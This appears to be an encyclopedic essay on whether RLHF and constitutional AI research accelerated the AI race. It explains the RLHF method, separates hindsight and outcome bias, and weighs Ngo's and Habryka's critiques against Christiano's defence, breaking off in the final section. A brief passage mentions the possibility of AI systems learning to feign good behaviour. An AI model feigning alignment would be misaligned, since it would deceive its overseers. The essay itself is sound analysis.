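# Hindsight bias in judging whether AI safety research accelerated AI capabilities

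## RLHF, constitutional AI and the judgments made about them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Researchers concerned with AI safety did much of the work that made it practical, first at OpenAI and DeepMind, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. After that launch, AI developers competed much harder on investment and releases, in what is usually called the AI race. Critics hold the safety researchers partly responsible for the race, and some add that the researchers should have foreseen it. Some make the same criticism of constitutional AI, a later method from Anthropic in which an AI model does much of the rating. Defenders reply that the techniques made little difference, or that the work was justified given what people knew at the time.

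The blogger henryaj makes one version of the charge in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a 2026 essay about effective altruism, a charitable movement in which concern about AI took hold early. The blogger writes that many members who worried about AI went on to hold important jobs at the companies that were speeding it up. RLHF is the essay's leading example. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early members, co-invented it as an alignment technique (a way of getting AI systems to do what people intend), but according to the blogger it turned out to be "essential for building the dangerous thing". The blogger admits that nobody knows the counterfactual and that all this might have happened anyway.

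### How the techniques work

RLHF starts from a language model trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. The model writes fluently, but answering a request well is a different task from continuing a web page. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so RLHF learns a substitute from people's choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets out the method in three steps and applies it to summaries of Reddit posts.

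The researchers first collected comparisons, in which a hired labeller read a post and picked the better of two summaries. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. The choices are noisy even with careful labellers. On a sample of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The next step is to train a reward model, a second network that takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, r. The difference between two summaries' numbers gives the probability that a person would prefer summary A to summary B:

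P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two summaries have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring summary to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices the labellers made. The network can then score new summaries without further human judgments.

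Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The quantity it maximises for a post x and a summary y is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model as it stood before this step, and β sets how much the second term counts. That term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Without it the language model could wander into text unlike anything the labellers had compared, where the reward model's scores mean little. In the summary experiments the gains were large. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human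 summaries, the figure was 43%.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to harmful requests according to a short list of written principles. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. A model also judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and these judgments replace human comparisons about harmlessness in an otherwise ordinary RLHF process. People still supply the comparisons about helpfulness.

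### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

RLHF is usually dated to June 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the one they liked better. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write a reward function by hand. The stated motive was partly safety, because an agent that maximises a badly specified goal may do something its designers never wanted. It is a little generous to say that they "co-invented" RLHF, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* cited a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings, some of it with the same basic approach, and presented its contribution as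 making the idea work with modern deep learning.

The method reached OpenAI's language models in September 2019, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They found that 5,000 human comparisons could change the style of a version of GPT-2, and people preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time. Summarising went less well, as even after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues followed in September 2020, with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers.

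On January 27, 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained with RLHF, would now be the default for developers who built on its models, after more than a year of beta testing. The company described this as the first application of its alignment research to its product. It also wrote that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues published the technical account, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in March. They had 40 contractors write example answers and rank outputs, and reported that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

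ChatGPT followed at the end of November. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* quotes a post about it by OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman, dated November 30, 2022. OpenAI (2022) wrote at the launch that it had trained the chatbot with the same methods as InstructGPT but collected the data slightly differently, by having trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model was newer than GPT-3 and had finished its main training early that year. Anyone with an account could use the chatbot for free.

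Bai and colleagues published the constitutional AI paper in December 2022, after ChatGPT's release. We can therefore tell that the paper did not prompt the release without settling a difficult counterfactual. Any contribution it made to the race must have come through what developers did afterwards.

The same few people co-wrote several of the papers from these five years. Christiano co-wrote the 2017, 2019, 2020 and InstructGPT papers, and Amodei co-wrote the first three and the constitutional AI paper. This is one reason critics so often focus on particular people.

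### Four judgments in one sentence

A critic who says that RLHF caused the race and that its developers should have known it would is making at least four separate judgments.

- The research had an effect. Without it the race would have come later, or gone more slowly, or drawn less money.
- The effect was predictable.
- The decision to do the research was unreasonable when the researchers made it.
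- Someone deserves blame.

The judgment about effect is *ex post*: it depends on what happened after the decision and on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The judgments about predictability and about the decision are *ex ante*, so they should be based only on what was available before the outcome. Blame usually involves both kinds of judgment, since people rarely blame anyone for a harm that did not occur, but most would also want to know what the person could have known.

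A medical case shows how much the four can differ. *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the psychological research by Roese and Vohs (2012), begins with a patient who sues her physician for missing a tumour on an X-ray. The film looks fine to the unaided eye, but a second physician, who has a later film on which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have seen it. Suppose the miss delayed treatment by a year and the delay harmed the patient. The first physician's reading then had an effect that was not predictable, because the film gave no sign of a tumour.

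If the film had instead shown a faint mark, of a type that proves to be a tumour in one patient out of 200, the physician could have foreseen the tumour as a real possibility. But if the only way to check was an operation that injures one patient in 50 about as badly as a year's delay would, waiting would still have been the right decision, since operating on every such patient would do more harm than it prevented. If a quick and harmless scan would have settled the matter, not ordering it would have been unreasonable. Even then, perhaps nobody would deserve blame if an illness that neither she nor anyone else had noticed was clouding her judgment that week.

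The same distinctions apply to RLHF. The research may have accelerated the race even though nobody could have foreseen that from a simulated robot's backflip in 2017. Or the risk may have been foreseeable but worth taking for the sake of safer systems. Or the decision may have been a poor one that an individual researcher made on the honest advice of better-informed colleagues. Each position accepts part of the criticism but rejects the next part, and someone who hears only a one-sentence judgment can't tell which part is in dispute.

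If an early item on the list fails, the researchers may still be at fault on a later one. A physician who skips a harmless and plainly necessary scan has decided badly even if the patient turns out to be healthy. Similarly, evidence that RLHF made little difference to the race would clear its developers of having caused it, but would leave open whether they took a reckless risk that happened to have little effect. Showing that their decision was sound would require separate evidence.

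Henryaj's essay moves between these judgments fairly quickly. Henryaj asserts an effect, hedges on the counterfactual, and then compares the researchers with the physicist Leo Szilard, who at first kept his findings on nuclear chain reactions from other scientists. Henryaj suggests that people worried about AI should perhaps have begun in the same way. That is a judgment about the decision, and it needs a premise about what the researchers could have foreseen in 2017 or 2019, which the essay does not supply for RLHF. The charge also depends on the premise that speeding up AI was bad, which not every critic accepts. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) assigns alignment researchers a major role in advancing AI capabilities and wants them held to account, but says he is not confident that the acceleration was bad for the world.

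### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Two well-known errors can distort judgments of this sort, and people often confuse them. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was beforehand. Roese and Vohs give the example of a voter who in August 2008 thinks Barack Obama has a 60% chance of winning the presidency but, after he wins in November, puts the August chances at 80% or more, a bias of at least 20 points.

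Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of hindsight bias. A person may misremember an earlier prediction ("I said it would happen"), may come to see the event as inevitable ("It had to happen"), or may credit themselves with foresight they lacked ("I knew it would happen"). They call the last form "foreseeability", but in law and ethics that word usually means that a reasonable person in that position could have anticipated such a consequence as a real possibility. The rest of this discussion uses the legal and ethical sense.

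A written record is some protection against misremembering. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the 2026 piece that prompted henryaj's essay, Dylan Matthews looks back on an effective altruism conference he attended in 2015. He left worried that speculation about AI was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people, and said so in Vox at the time. He now finds it extremely obvious that he was wrong, but the old article makes it hard for him to believe that this was obvious to him then.

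Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision better or worse because of its result, even when the decision-maker's information was the same. Two physicians might see identical films with a faint mark and both decide to wait. One patient stays well and the other has a tumour. A reviewer who agrees that the risk was one in 200 in both cases but still rates the second physician lower shows outcome bias without hindsight bias, because the result changed the reviewer's rating of the decision but not the estimate of the risk.

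Hindsight bias first affects how predictable people think the race was. That can then lead them to judge the decision more harshly and blame the researchers more, since ignoring a likely harm is worse than ignoring a remote one. Outcome bias directly affects how people judge the decision, and therefore how much they blame the researchers. Someone could estimate quite accurately how likely a race looked in 2019 and still condemn the researchers more harshly because a race followed.

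Hindsight bias is less of a problem for the judgment about effect, because knowing what happened is part of the evidence for it, but it can still distort that judgment. Roese and Vohs report the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that people can appreciate how many causes and outcomes are tangled together in the future, but when they look back they focus on the one outcome that occurred and assume a much simpler chain of causes. The account in which RLHF led to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT to the race, is a simple chain of this kind, and may overstate the importance of RLHF. The feeling that the race was inevitable can also work in the researchers' favour, if it makes people think the race would have started just as soon whatever the researchers did.

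It is still reasonable to learn from results. Roese and Vohs argue that later knowledge is useful for present actions and future plans but misleading when judging how well someone decided without it. Similarly, the law in many countries requires defendants to be judged only by what they could reasonably have known when they acted. A critic who remembers their own foresight as better than it was may still be right that the race was predictable. The bias is only the amount by which a judgment of predictability exceeds what the evidence supported beforehand, so measuring it in a particular case requires an estimate made before the outcome.

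## The view that safety research drove the race and its authors should have known

Richard Ngo, who makes the most detailed case for this view, used to work with many of the people he criticises. He joined DeepMind in 2018 as a research engineer in AI safety and moved to OpenAI in 2021, where he worked on forecasting and governance. His 2026 series of posts, *What just happened?*, is a history of what he calls the alignment community, the loose network of researchers, funders and writers concerned with aligning advanced AI. He writes that the community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but that it "has mostly pushed the world in the opposite direction", and that some of its members gained a lot of power by doing so.

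Models that follow instructions better are also more useful, so the plan allowed research that made AI more capable as long as it helped alignment more than capabilities. But whether a project did so depends on what would have happened without it, and people who badly want to do a project can usually think of some future in which it helps. Ngo thinks the temptation to reason this way grew as effective altruists became influential in the field and began to justify research directly by its expected consequences. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early theoretical work, the plan had been more of a background consideration.

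Ngo calls what followed "pragmatic alignment". People accepted arguments of this kind from one another and almost never said in public that someone was abusing such arguments. Ngo includes himself in this group. While writing *What just happened?*, he went back to an old post on the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

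### Alignment research at three companies

Paul Christiano is the central figure at OpenAI in Ngo's history. His writing persuaded many researchers that scaling up existing methods might produce AI of roughly human ability, and that they could therefore start working on its alignment straight away. Around 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for supervising AI on tasks too hard for a person to check alone. In Irving's, two models would debate the answer in front of a human judge. The three researchers justified RLHF as a first step towards such schemes. OpenAI took that step in a series of papers ending with InstructGPT, but few of the later steps followed. Ngo sees little to distinguish those papers from the work of someone far-sighted who simply wanted to maximise capabilities.

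Meanwhile Dario Amodei was pushing OpenAI to build larger language models, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed them. In 2019 he told Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", according to a passage Ngo quotes from *Empire of AI*, her book about OpenAI. He later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 processors. OpenAI then built WebGPT, a version of the model that could browse the internet. John Schulman, who ran the project, defended it as alignment research, arguing that a model that can look things up should be more honest. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and Ngo understands that it inherited much of WebGPT's code.

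By then Irving had left OpenAI for DeepMind, where most senior researchers expected general intelligence to come from agents acting in simulated worlds and paid little attention to language models. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. *What just happened?* draws here on *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind in which Sebastian Mallaby credits Irving's arrival with shifting the company towards language models.

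Anthropic's first paper described its general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for studying alignment. Ngo finds this absurd, since the company was building a highly capable system in order to have something to align. In his history, he presents constitutional AI more as a failure to advance alignment than as a cause of the race. He writes that it was a first step toward handing more and more of the checking to AI models, instead of designing principled ways for people to verify what a model was doing. He also gives Anthropic credit for not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out.

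Much of this rests on Ngo's memory and on what former colleagues told him, and he has had to correct some of it. He accused Amodei of being unwilling to delay even the 2020 scaling laws paper, which showed that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power. He retracted the accusation after commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months. But no one replying to the series has seriously disputed its main factual claim, that people who thought of themselves as working on alignment played a large part in building the three leading chatbots under development in 2022.

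### The argument that it would happen anyway

According to Ngo, people who feared advanced AI helped to build it because of a mistake he calls "jumping down the slippery slope". Someone thinks an outcome is so certain that it hardly matters whether they contribute to it. They then contribute for some smaller benefit, and become one of the main forces bringing the outcome about. His central example is an email that Sam Altman sent to Elon Musk before they founded OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

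This is a poor example of an honest mistake. One commenter replied that Altman had simply seen a chance to gain power and taken it, and Ngo himself thinks that many of Altman's instincts were about accumulating power. The argument that someone else would do it anyway is more troubling when it comes from people who sincerely wanted to slow things down, because the someone else was often another of them. Suppose three laboratories are each a few months from launching a chatbot. Each can truthfully say that holding back alone would achieve very little, because another would soon launch, but if all three held back, the delay might be years. Ngo thinks something like this happened in 2022, and calls it a colossal failure of coordination at the very least. He thinks people should choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group than themselves.

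He also rejects the excuse on moral grounds. When two groups both do something harmful, and either's action would have been enough to cause the harm, he holds both responsible. That seems right about blame, but holding both responsible does not make the harm any larger.

Ngo also cites the $30 million that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. The grant looked like 3% of the $1 billion that donors had pledged at OpenAI's launch, but OpenAI reportedly received only $133 million in donations, so Ngo puts the grant's true share at over 20%. This shows that a contribution can turn out to be much larger than the contributor supposed. It is weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy should have known better, because the 20% figure depends on how much the other donors eventually paid, which nobody could have been sure of in 2017.

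Ngo thinks somebody would eventually have scaled up language models, because computing power was getting steadily cheaper. He therefore disagrees with Hao, who comes close to saying that language models were avoidable when she writes that the race to scale them up could only have started at OpenAI. But he objects to the assumption that somebody else would have done it just as soon.

### The narrow charge and the wide one

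Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a more limited accusation in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, in reply to a defence of RLHF by Christiano. Habryka argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models, which was that earlier chatbots often said things that embarrassed their makers. He thought the main alternative, supervised training in which a model imitates sample conversations, would have been far more laborious and given developers less precise control. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of research spending, mostly thanks to RLHF, and said he had been making the point about commercial obstacles since before the launch.

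Habryka also doubted that others would have done the same work. He could find no capabilities-focused laboratory other than Anthropic that had built its own RLHF system, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow also had a link to OpenAI through Irving, who had come from there. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected the method to fail, which makes his testimony useful. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he says of the raw language models, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

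Ngo agrees with Habryka and cites the labellers' preference for the small InstructGPT model over one more than 100 times larger. He believes the larger model had supervised training, which would make this a direct test of RLHF against it. But the larger model was the original GPT-3, so the result shows the combined effect of sample answers and RLHF. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluator METR, pointed out to him that the small model had probably learned the tastes of the particular labellers who judged it. Ngo has since accepted that this could greatly reduce the 100-fold figure.

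The narrow charge therefore depends on whether supervised training would have produced a chatbot that was nearly as good. The wide charge is that safety-minded people founded laboratories, recruited for them and led the scaling of language models, and it would stand even if RLHF had made no difference to ChatGPT. In his exchange with Habryka, Christiano wrote that the big argument for a negative impact came from safety-motivated people helping to train language models, not from RLHF.

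Some of the best evidence for the wide charge comes from the people it concerns. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei says that "the whole reason" for scaling up the models at OpenAI was that the existing ones were not smart enough for RLHF. Chris Olah, another founder, adds that the scaling work was part of the safety team Amodei had started there, because its members believed that forecasting AI trends would help them get people to take safety seriously, and Amodei confirms this. If they remember correctly, RLHF may have contributed to the race in a way that Habryka's argument leaves out, because the wish to try it was a reason to build GPT-3, even if supervised training would have made an equally good chatbot.

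"The whole reason" is probably too strong. GPT-1, the first model in the line, was mainly the project of two other researchers, Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, and Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. The wide charge also doesn't apply equally to everyone. Mallaby writes that the aggressive scaling favoured by Amodei, Irving and Christiano was "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race", but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. A single verdict on "the safety researchers" hides these differences, since Christiano may bear considerable responsibility under the narrow charge and much less under the wide one, while the reverse could easily be true of Amodei.

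Nielsen (2025), a physicist at the Astera Institute, makes a still broader version of the wide charge. He argues that much alignment research is well-intentioned but speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the main danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would put within reach, including the power to make dangerous technologies more easily, and that this danger remains even if no AI ever escapes human control. On that view, Ngo's original plan to advance alignment faster than capabilities would not have been enough, because a perfectly obedient AI could still help somebody build a terrible weapon.

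### The missing comparison

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, commented on Ngo's first post that it is easy to point to alignment research that accelerated capabilities. But she asked what the ratio between alignment and capabilities would look like if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. Ngo never makes this comparison in the series. Without that research, perhaps other people would have built the same chatbots a year or two later, with less understanding of how to control them.

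Ngo answered that he was mainly using the history as an example of leaders working against their own stated goals. He wanted it to become common knowledge that something was wrong with the way they made strategic choices. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise AI on tasks that are hard to check, pressed him under *What just happened?*. When Marks read about Christiano's choices, he thought he would have done the same, so he was prepared to change course if those choices had made things worse. But he wanted the benefits counted as carefully as the harms. He argued that many of the most visible faults of AI products are failures of alignment, so almost any progress on alignment will make the products easier to sell, and showing that it did so is far from decisive evidence against it. Ngo replied that this accounting would require evaluating counterfactuals that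 he doesn't think anyone can evaluate reliably.

Part of the disagreement is about which hypothetical world to compare with ours. A commenter named Tom thought it unclear whether the community had done harm overall, but quite plausible that it had failed to advance alignment relative to capabilities. He expected that if safety-minded people had all refused to work on capabilities, alignment would be further along by the time AI reached its present level. Another commenter objected that the natural comparison was a world without such people, and Tom agreed that the community had probably not set alignment back compared with that world. Both can be right, because the community may have done some good but much less than it could have. That is a real criticism, but a milder one than having made things worse.

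In his answer to Taylor, Ngo shifts the charge from the effect of the research to the honesty of the reasoning behind it. He proposes a norm that when people defend their work by appealing to counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate, others should assume they are rationalising, unless they have shown a lot of integrity. A commenter named Lukas replied that he saw no good alternative to such reasoning, and that a norm this strict would rule out too many plausibly good strategies. Ngo's own claim that few events have ever sped up AI as much as ChatGPT's launch also relies on a counterfactual, since it depends on what would have happened without the launch. His norm would therefore exclude much of the case against safety research as well as the defence of it.

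Ngo has evidence of rationalising that does not depend on how things turned out. Several people at OpenAI defended rapid progress by pointing to an "overhang", a stock of unused potential that could produce a sudden and dangerous jump if left alone. They said that using it up early would make later progress slower and safer. Ngo observes that safety-minded people made this argument for speeding up one ingredient of AI after another, each time assuming that some other ingredient would stay scarce. Altman told him that faster progress on algorithms would relieve an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to that overhang. An argument that changes to suit each new project is suspicious whatever the result. But the case against Altman does not apply to Christiano or Irving, who may have believed what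 they said.

### What the researchers could have seen

Ngo's best evidence that the researchers should have known is that some people in the same community limited what they shared. MIRI kept its research private by default because it might advance capabilities. A researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, more than a year before it became common. Ngo understands that, for the same reason, she did not publicise it widely. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, wrote in reply to *What just happened?* that his group had identified several easy ways to make language models more capable in early 2023 and had not written them up. He added that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take, and that his group had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

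The general idea that safety research might speed up AI was familiar, and acting on it was possible, though it would have required sacrifices. But this doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen what RLHF in particular would do. An OpenAI researcher who had also argued for keeping quiet about chain-of-thought prompting was later unsure that it had made any difference.

A commenter told Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and one of the most pessimistic people in the field, had praised an early RLHF paper. Ngo had not known this, and said that it should noticeably change his view, perhaps moving him a bit away from thinking that things had gone badly in a predictable way and towards thinking that RLHF was "a reasonable bet at the time" that looks bad only in hindsight. The evidence may deserve less weight than he gave it. The paper was the 2020 study of summaries, and another commenter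 explained that Yudkowsky had mainly liked one part of it, in which the researchers anticipated that their method would break down if they pushed it too hard and then measured how far it could go. He could have admired that experiment without considering whether RLHF would help to sell chatbots.

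## The view that the effect was small and the decision sound

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and said he still stood by the decision. The January 25 post, which drew a reply from Habryka, claims that the research had large benefits for alignment and did little to speed up AI. His defence could hold even if one of these claims is overstated, since large benefits could justify some acceleration, and modest benefits would be enough if the acceleration was tiny.

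### Why start with RLHF

Christiano had thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people, perhaps helped by other AIs, rate its actions by their likely consequences, and then train it to take highly rated actions. He also expected simple versions of this to have problems, because people often can't tell what an action will lead to, and a capable system might behave well until it could do serious harm faster than anyone could respond. He was interested in addressing these problems with more elaborate ways of learning from human judgment. In iterated amplification, for example, a person splits a hard question into parts for AI assistants to work on, and the AI being trained learns from the combined answer. Like Irving's debates, this requires a model to learn from judgments that are slow and expensive to collect.

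According to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that even the simple version of RLHF was impractical, and so did many alignment researchers, so they had little interest in its deeper flaws. He hoped a working system would change that, because it is hard to interest people in a problem RLHF would not solve before anyone has built RLHF or seen the problem. Building it would also show which predicted failures were real and give safety researchers practice turning theory into working software. He thinks a field that avoided everything useful to AI companies would be badly prepared to put its own ideas into practice.

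Sam Marks similarly argues in his reply to *What just happened?* that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debating helped or whether ordinary human ratings would have done just as well. Marks thinks Christiano's arguments mostly look solid in retrospect, though he is hardly a neutral judge, since he would have made the same choices.

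Christiano meant to finish RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018 and to have a prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He writes that both estimates were about 2.5 times too optimistic. In the comments under his post, he conceded that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only later. He had expected debate, and methods that split a task into parts, to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about 100. He finds this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, since researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suit small models.

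Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to move on to the harder methods, and writes that neither went very far. The benefits of starting early were therefore probably smaller than Christiano had hoped. It is harder to say that he should have known this in 2017, when OpenAI had not yet trained its first GPT and he had little evidence of how large a model would have to be to debate usefully.

A more basic objection is that training on human judgments can never make a very powerful AI safe, so the first step was pointless. Christiano accepts that this would be a powerful argument if true, largely because most of the benefits he claims would not be real. He replies that nearly all the predicted failures concern systems beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. He also thinks it is unclear whether AI systems will learn to feign good behaviour despite simple countermeasures. He finds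 the existing arguments for this plausible, but not strong enough to justify 90% confidence rather than 50%. Much of the disagreement about RLHF depends on this dispute. Someone who thought the approach hopeless would have considered even a few days of acceleration unjustified in 2017, while Christiano could reasonably accept much more.

### A small part of a large field

Christiano generally expects little acceleration because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. He adds that progress has diminishing returns, so each extra person contributes less when many people work on AI at once. He therefore thinks the default assumption should be that safety research accounts for a small part of total progress. He allows that the details of a particular case can overturn this assumption, but thinks most safety people who allege acceleration don't look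 at the details realistically.

Rough figures support him on headcount. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post lamenting how few people work on the problem, estimates that there are about 300 full-time technical safety researchers and at least 100,000 machine learning researchers. That makes safety researchers about 0.3% of the field. But the post also counts about 7 people on the scalable alignment team at OpenAI, the company that launched ChatGPT, out of roughly 400 people there. That is nearly 2%, about six times the share in the field as a whole. That count also leaves out people such as Amodei, who had scaled up GPT-3 but had since left.

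The point about diminishing returns fits RLHF poorly. One more researcher adds little when many people are already working on a problem, but by Christiano's account almost no one was working on this one, because most people thought it impractical. The work also went beyond alignment. He recalls that Irving's team had to build significant infrastructure for scaling and working with language models, because it was doing its research while others were developing GPT-2.

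Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote responding to differing readings of it, including Habryka's and Nielsen's. He makes a "wild" guess that his part in RLHF and in early language model training at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He adds that this is in some sense a big acceleration, and that it would be wrong to dismiss it as "not that important", which is close to how he had described RLHF's commercial value in the post.

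This estimate is hard to reconcile with the argument from small numbers. If 100,000 researchers all contributed equally, each would account for 0.001% of progress, so a few tenths of a percent is hundreds of times the average. The field was smaller in 2017, which would reduce the multiple, but Christiano evidently doesn't consider himself typical. The share of researchers who work on safety is a reasonable starting point for estimating their effect when nothing else is known about them, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a handful of people at the center of the field's most important project.

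The footnote also covers only one person's effect. If ten colleagues each had a separate effect of the same size, together they would have brought powerful AI forward by about six weeks. That is still modest, but judging safety research as a whole requires adding up everyone's effects.

### Doing early what others would have done later

Christiano also thinks that RLHF would have happened anyway. In January 2023 he wrote that it did not yet matter much to AI companies' revenue, partly because training on sample conversations worked nearly as well, a claim Habryka disputes. He argued that as RLHF became more important commercially, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after the success of GPT-3, so Christiano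 thought he would have arrived at RLHF, or something equally good, without help. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it removed a commercial obstacle.

Habryka remembered the debate before ChatGPT differently. He recalled people who worked on RLHF saying that their research mattered partly because it might well not happen otherwise. He also recalled Christiano doubting that RLHF would have a large commercial effect, because if it would, people focused on capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka said he might be misremembering. Christiano answered that he had never thought RLHF would go undeveloped. He saw value in developing it sooner, so that researchers could start on the next step, and in steering people towards a cleaner and more flexible method than the improvised ones they might otherwise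 have used.

Safety work can be entirely replaceable and still be worth doing early. Suppose companies would have developed RLHF themselves in 2022, once their models were good enough to sell, but safety researchers had it working in 2019. Follow-up research would start three years earlier, while products would arrive no sooner if they were waiting for better models anyway. The early start would then have a large benefit and almost no downside.

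However, Christiano's account makes this example look too favourable. Follow-up research could not make full use of the extra years, because debate and similar methods turned out to need much larger models too. The early start also probably brought products forward somewhat. Christiano writes that the 2020 study of summaries polished the method until it seemed "production-ready". Some members of his team then began applying it to OpenAI's products, in the project that became InstructGPT. In a separate exchange about InstructGPT, he wrote that companies were adopting RLHF more quickly than they otherwise would. He counted this as a success, because he thought many people in the laboratories had come to understand the remaining alignment problems better. But if adoption came sooner, some of the commercial effect probably did too.

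The work can have been both useful and replaceable, but its benefit and its harm both depend on how much earlier it made RLHF arrive. If RLHF arrived only a few months early, it can't have sped up the race much or given alignment research much of a head start. If it arrived years early, both effects might be large. To claim a large benefit and little harm, Christiano has to explain why the early start helped research much more than it helped products. His best explanation is that he and his colleagues did the work before it was commercially important, which is more convincing for the 2017 work on simulated robots than for the 2020 work on production-ready summaries.

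### Progress stored up for later

Christiano thought that even if avoiding RLHF had delayed AI progress, other effects would have cancelled most of the benefit. He argues that people would have underestimated for longer what AI systems could do, so progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Other people at OpenAI also used this "overhang" argument to defend rapid progress. Christiano applies the same reasoning to the size of models. He would much rather that the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, presumably because developers who are already spending heavily have less room for a sudden increase. He also expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones, so he values time at that stage more than time now.

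He also had a more intuitive objection. Slowing AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want reminded him of lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. That policy might hold taxes down, but the remaining taxes would do more damage.

In October 2023, Paul Christiano gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a rough estimate of the trade-off in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He guessed that if AI development slowed by a year at that point, faster progress later would cancel about half of the delay, or perhaps two-thirds, leaving a net delay of four to six months. He said that slowing down would be good on balance. On his numbers, then, the overhang argument can reduce the harm from acceleration but not eliminate it.

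Ngo doubts that the discount is so large. In the simplest model of progress, doing something earlier lets people do more later, and he points out that Christiano had himself argued that AI would gradually speed up its own development. The effects of an early push should then compound. Marks, who defends most of Christiano's case, thinks that the arguments about overhangs look "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Spending has also kept rising, and Ngo cites a report that five technology companies now put more into capital projects than the whole world invests in oil and natural gas production. Earlier spending was supposed to leave less room for later growth, but a great deal of room remained. Christiano could not have known that in 2018, though he could have asked how anyone would tell when spending could no longer grow much.

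### What the defence owes to hindsight

Christiano could have given much of this defence in 2017, without knowing about ChatGPT. Its *ex ante* arguments are that researchers should try a basic method before a harder one, that there were few safety researchers, that companies would eventually develop RLHF themselves, and that a delay might lead to faster progress later.

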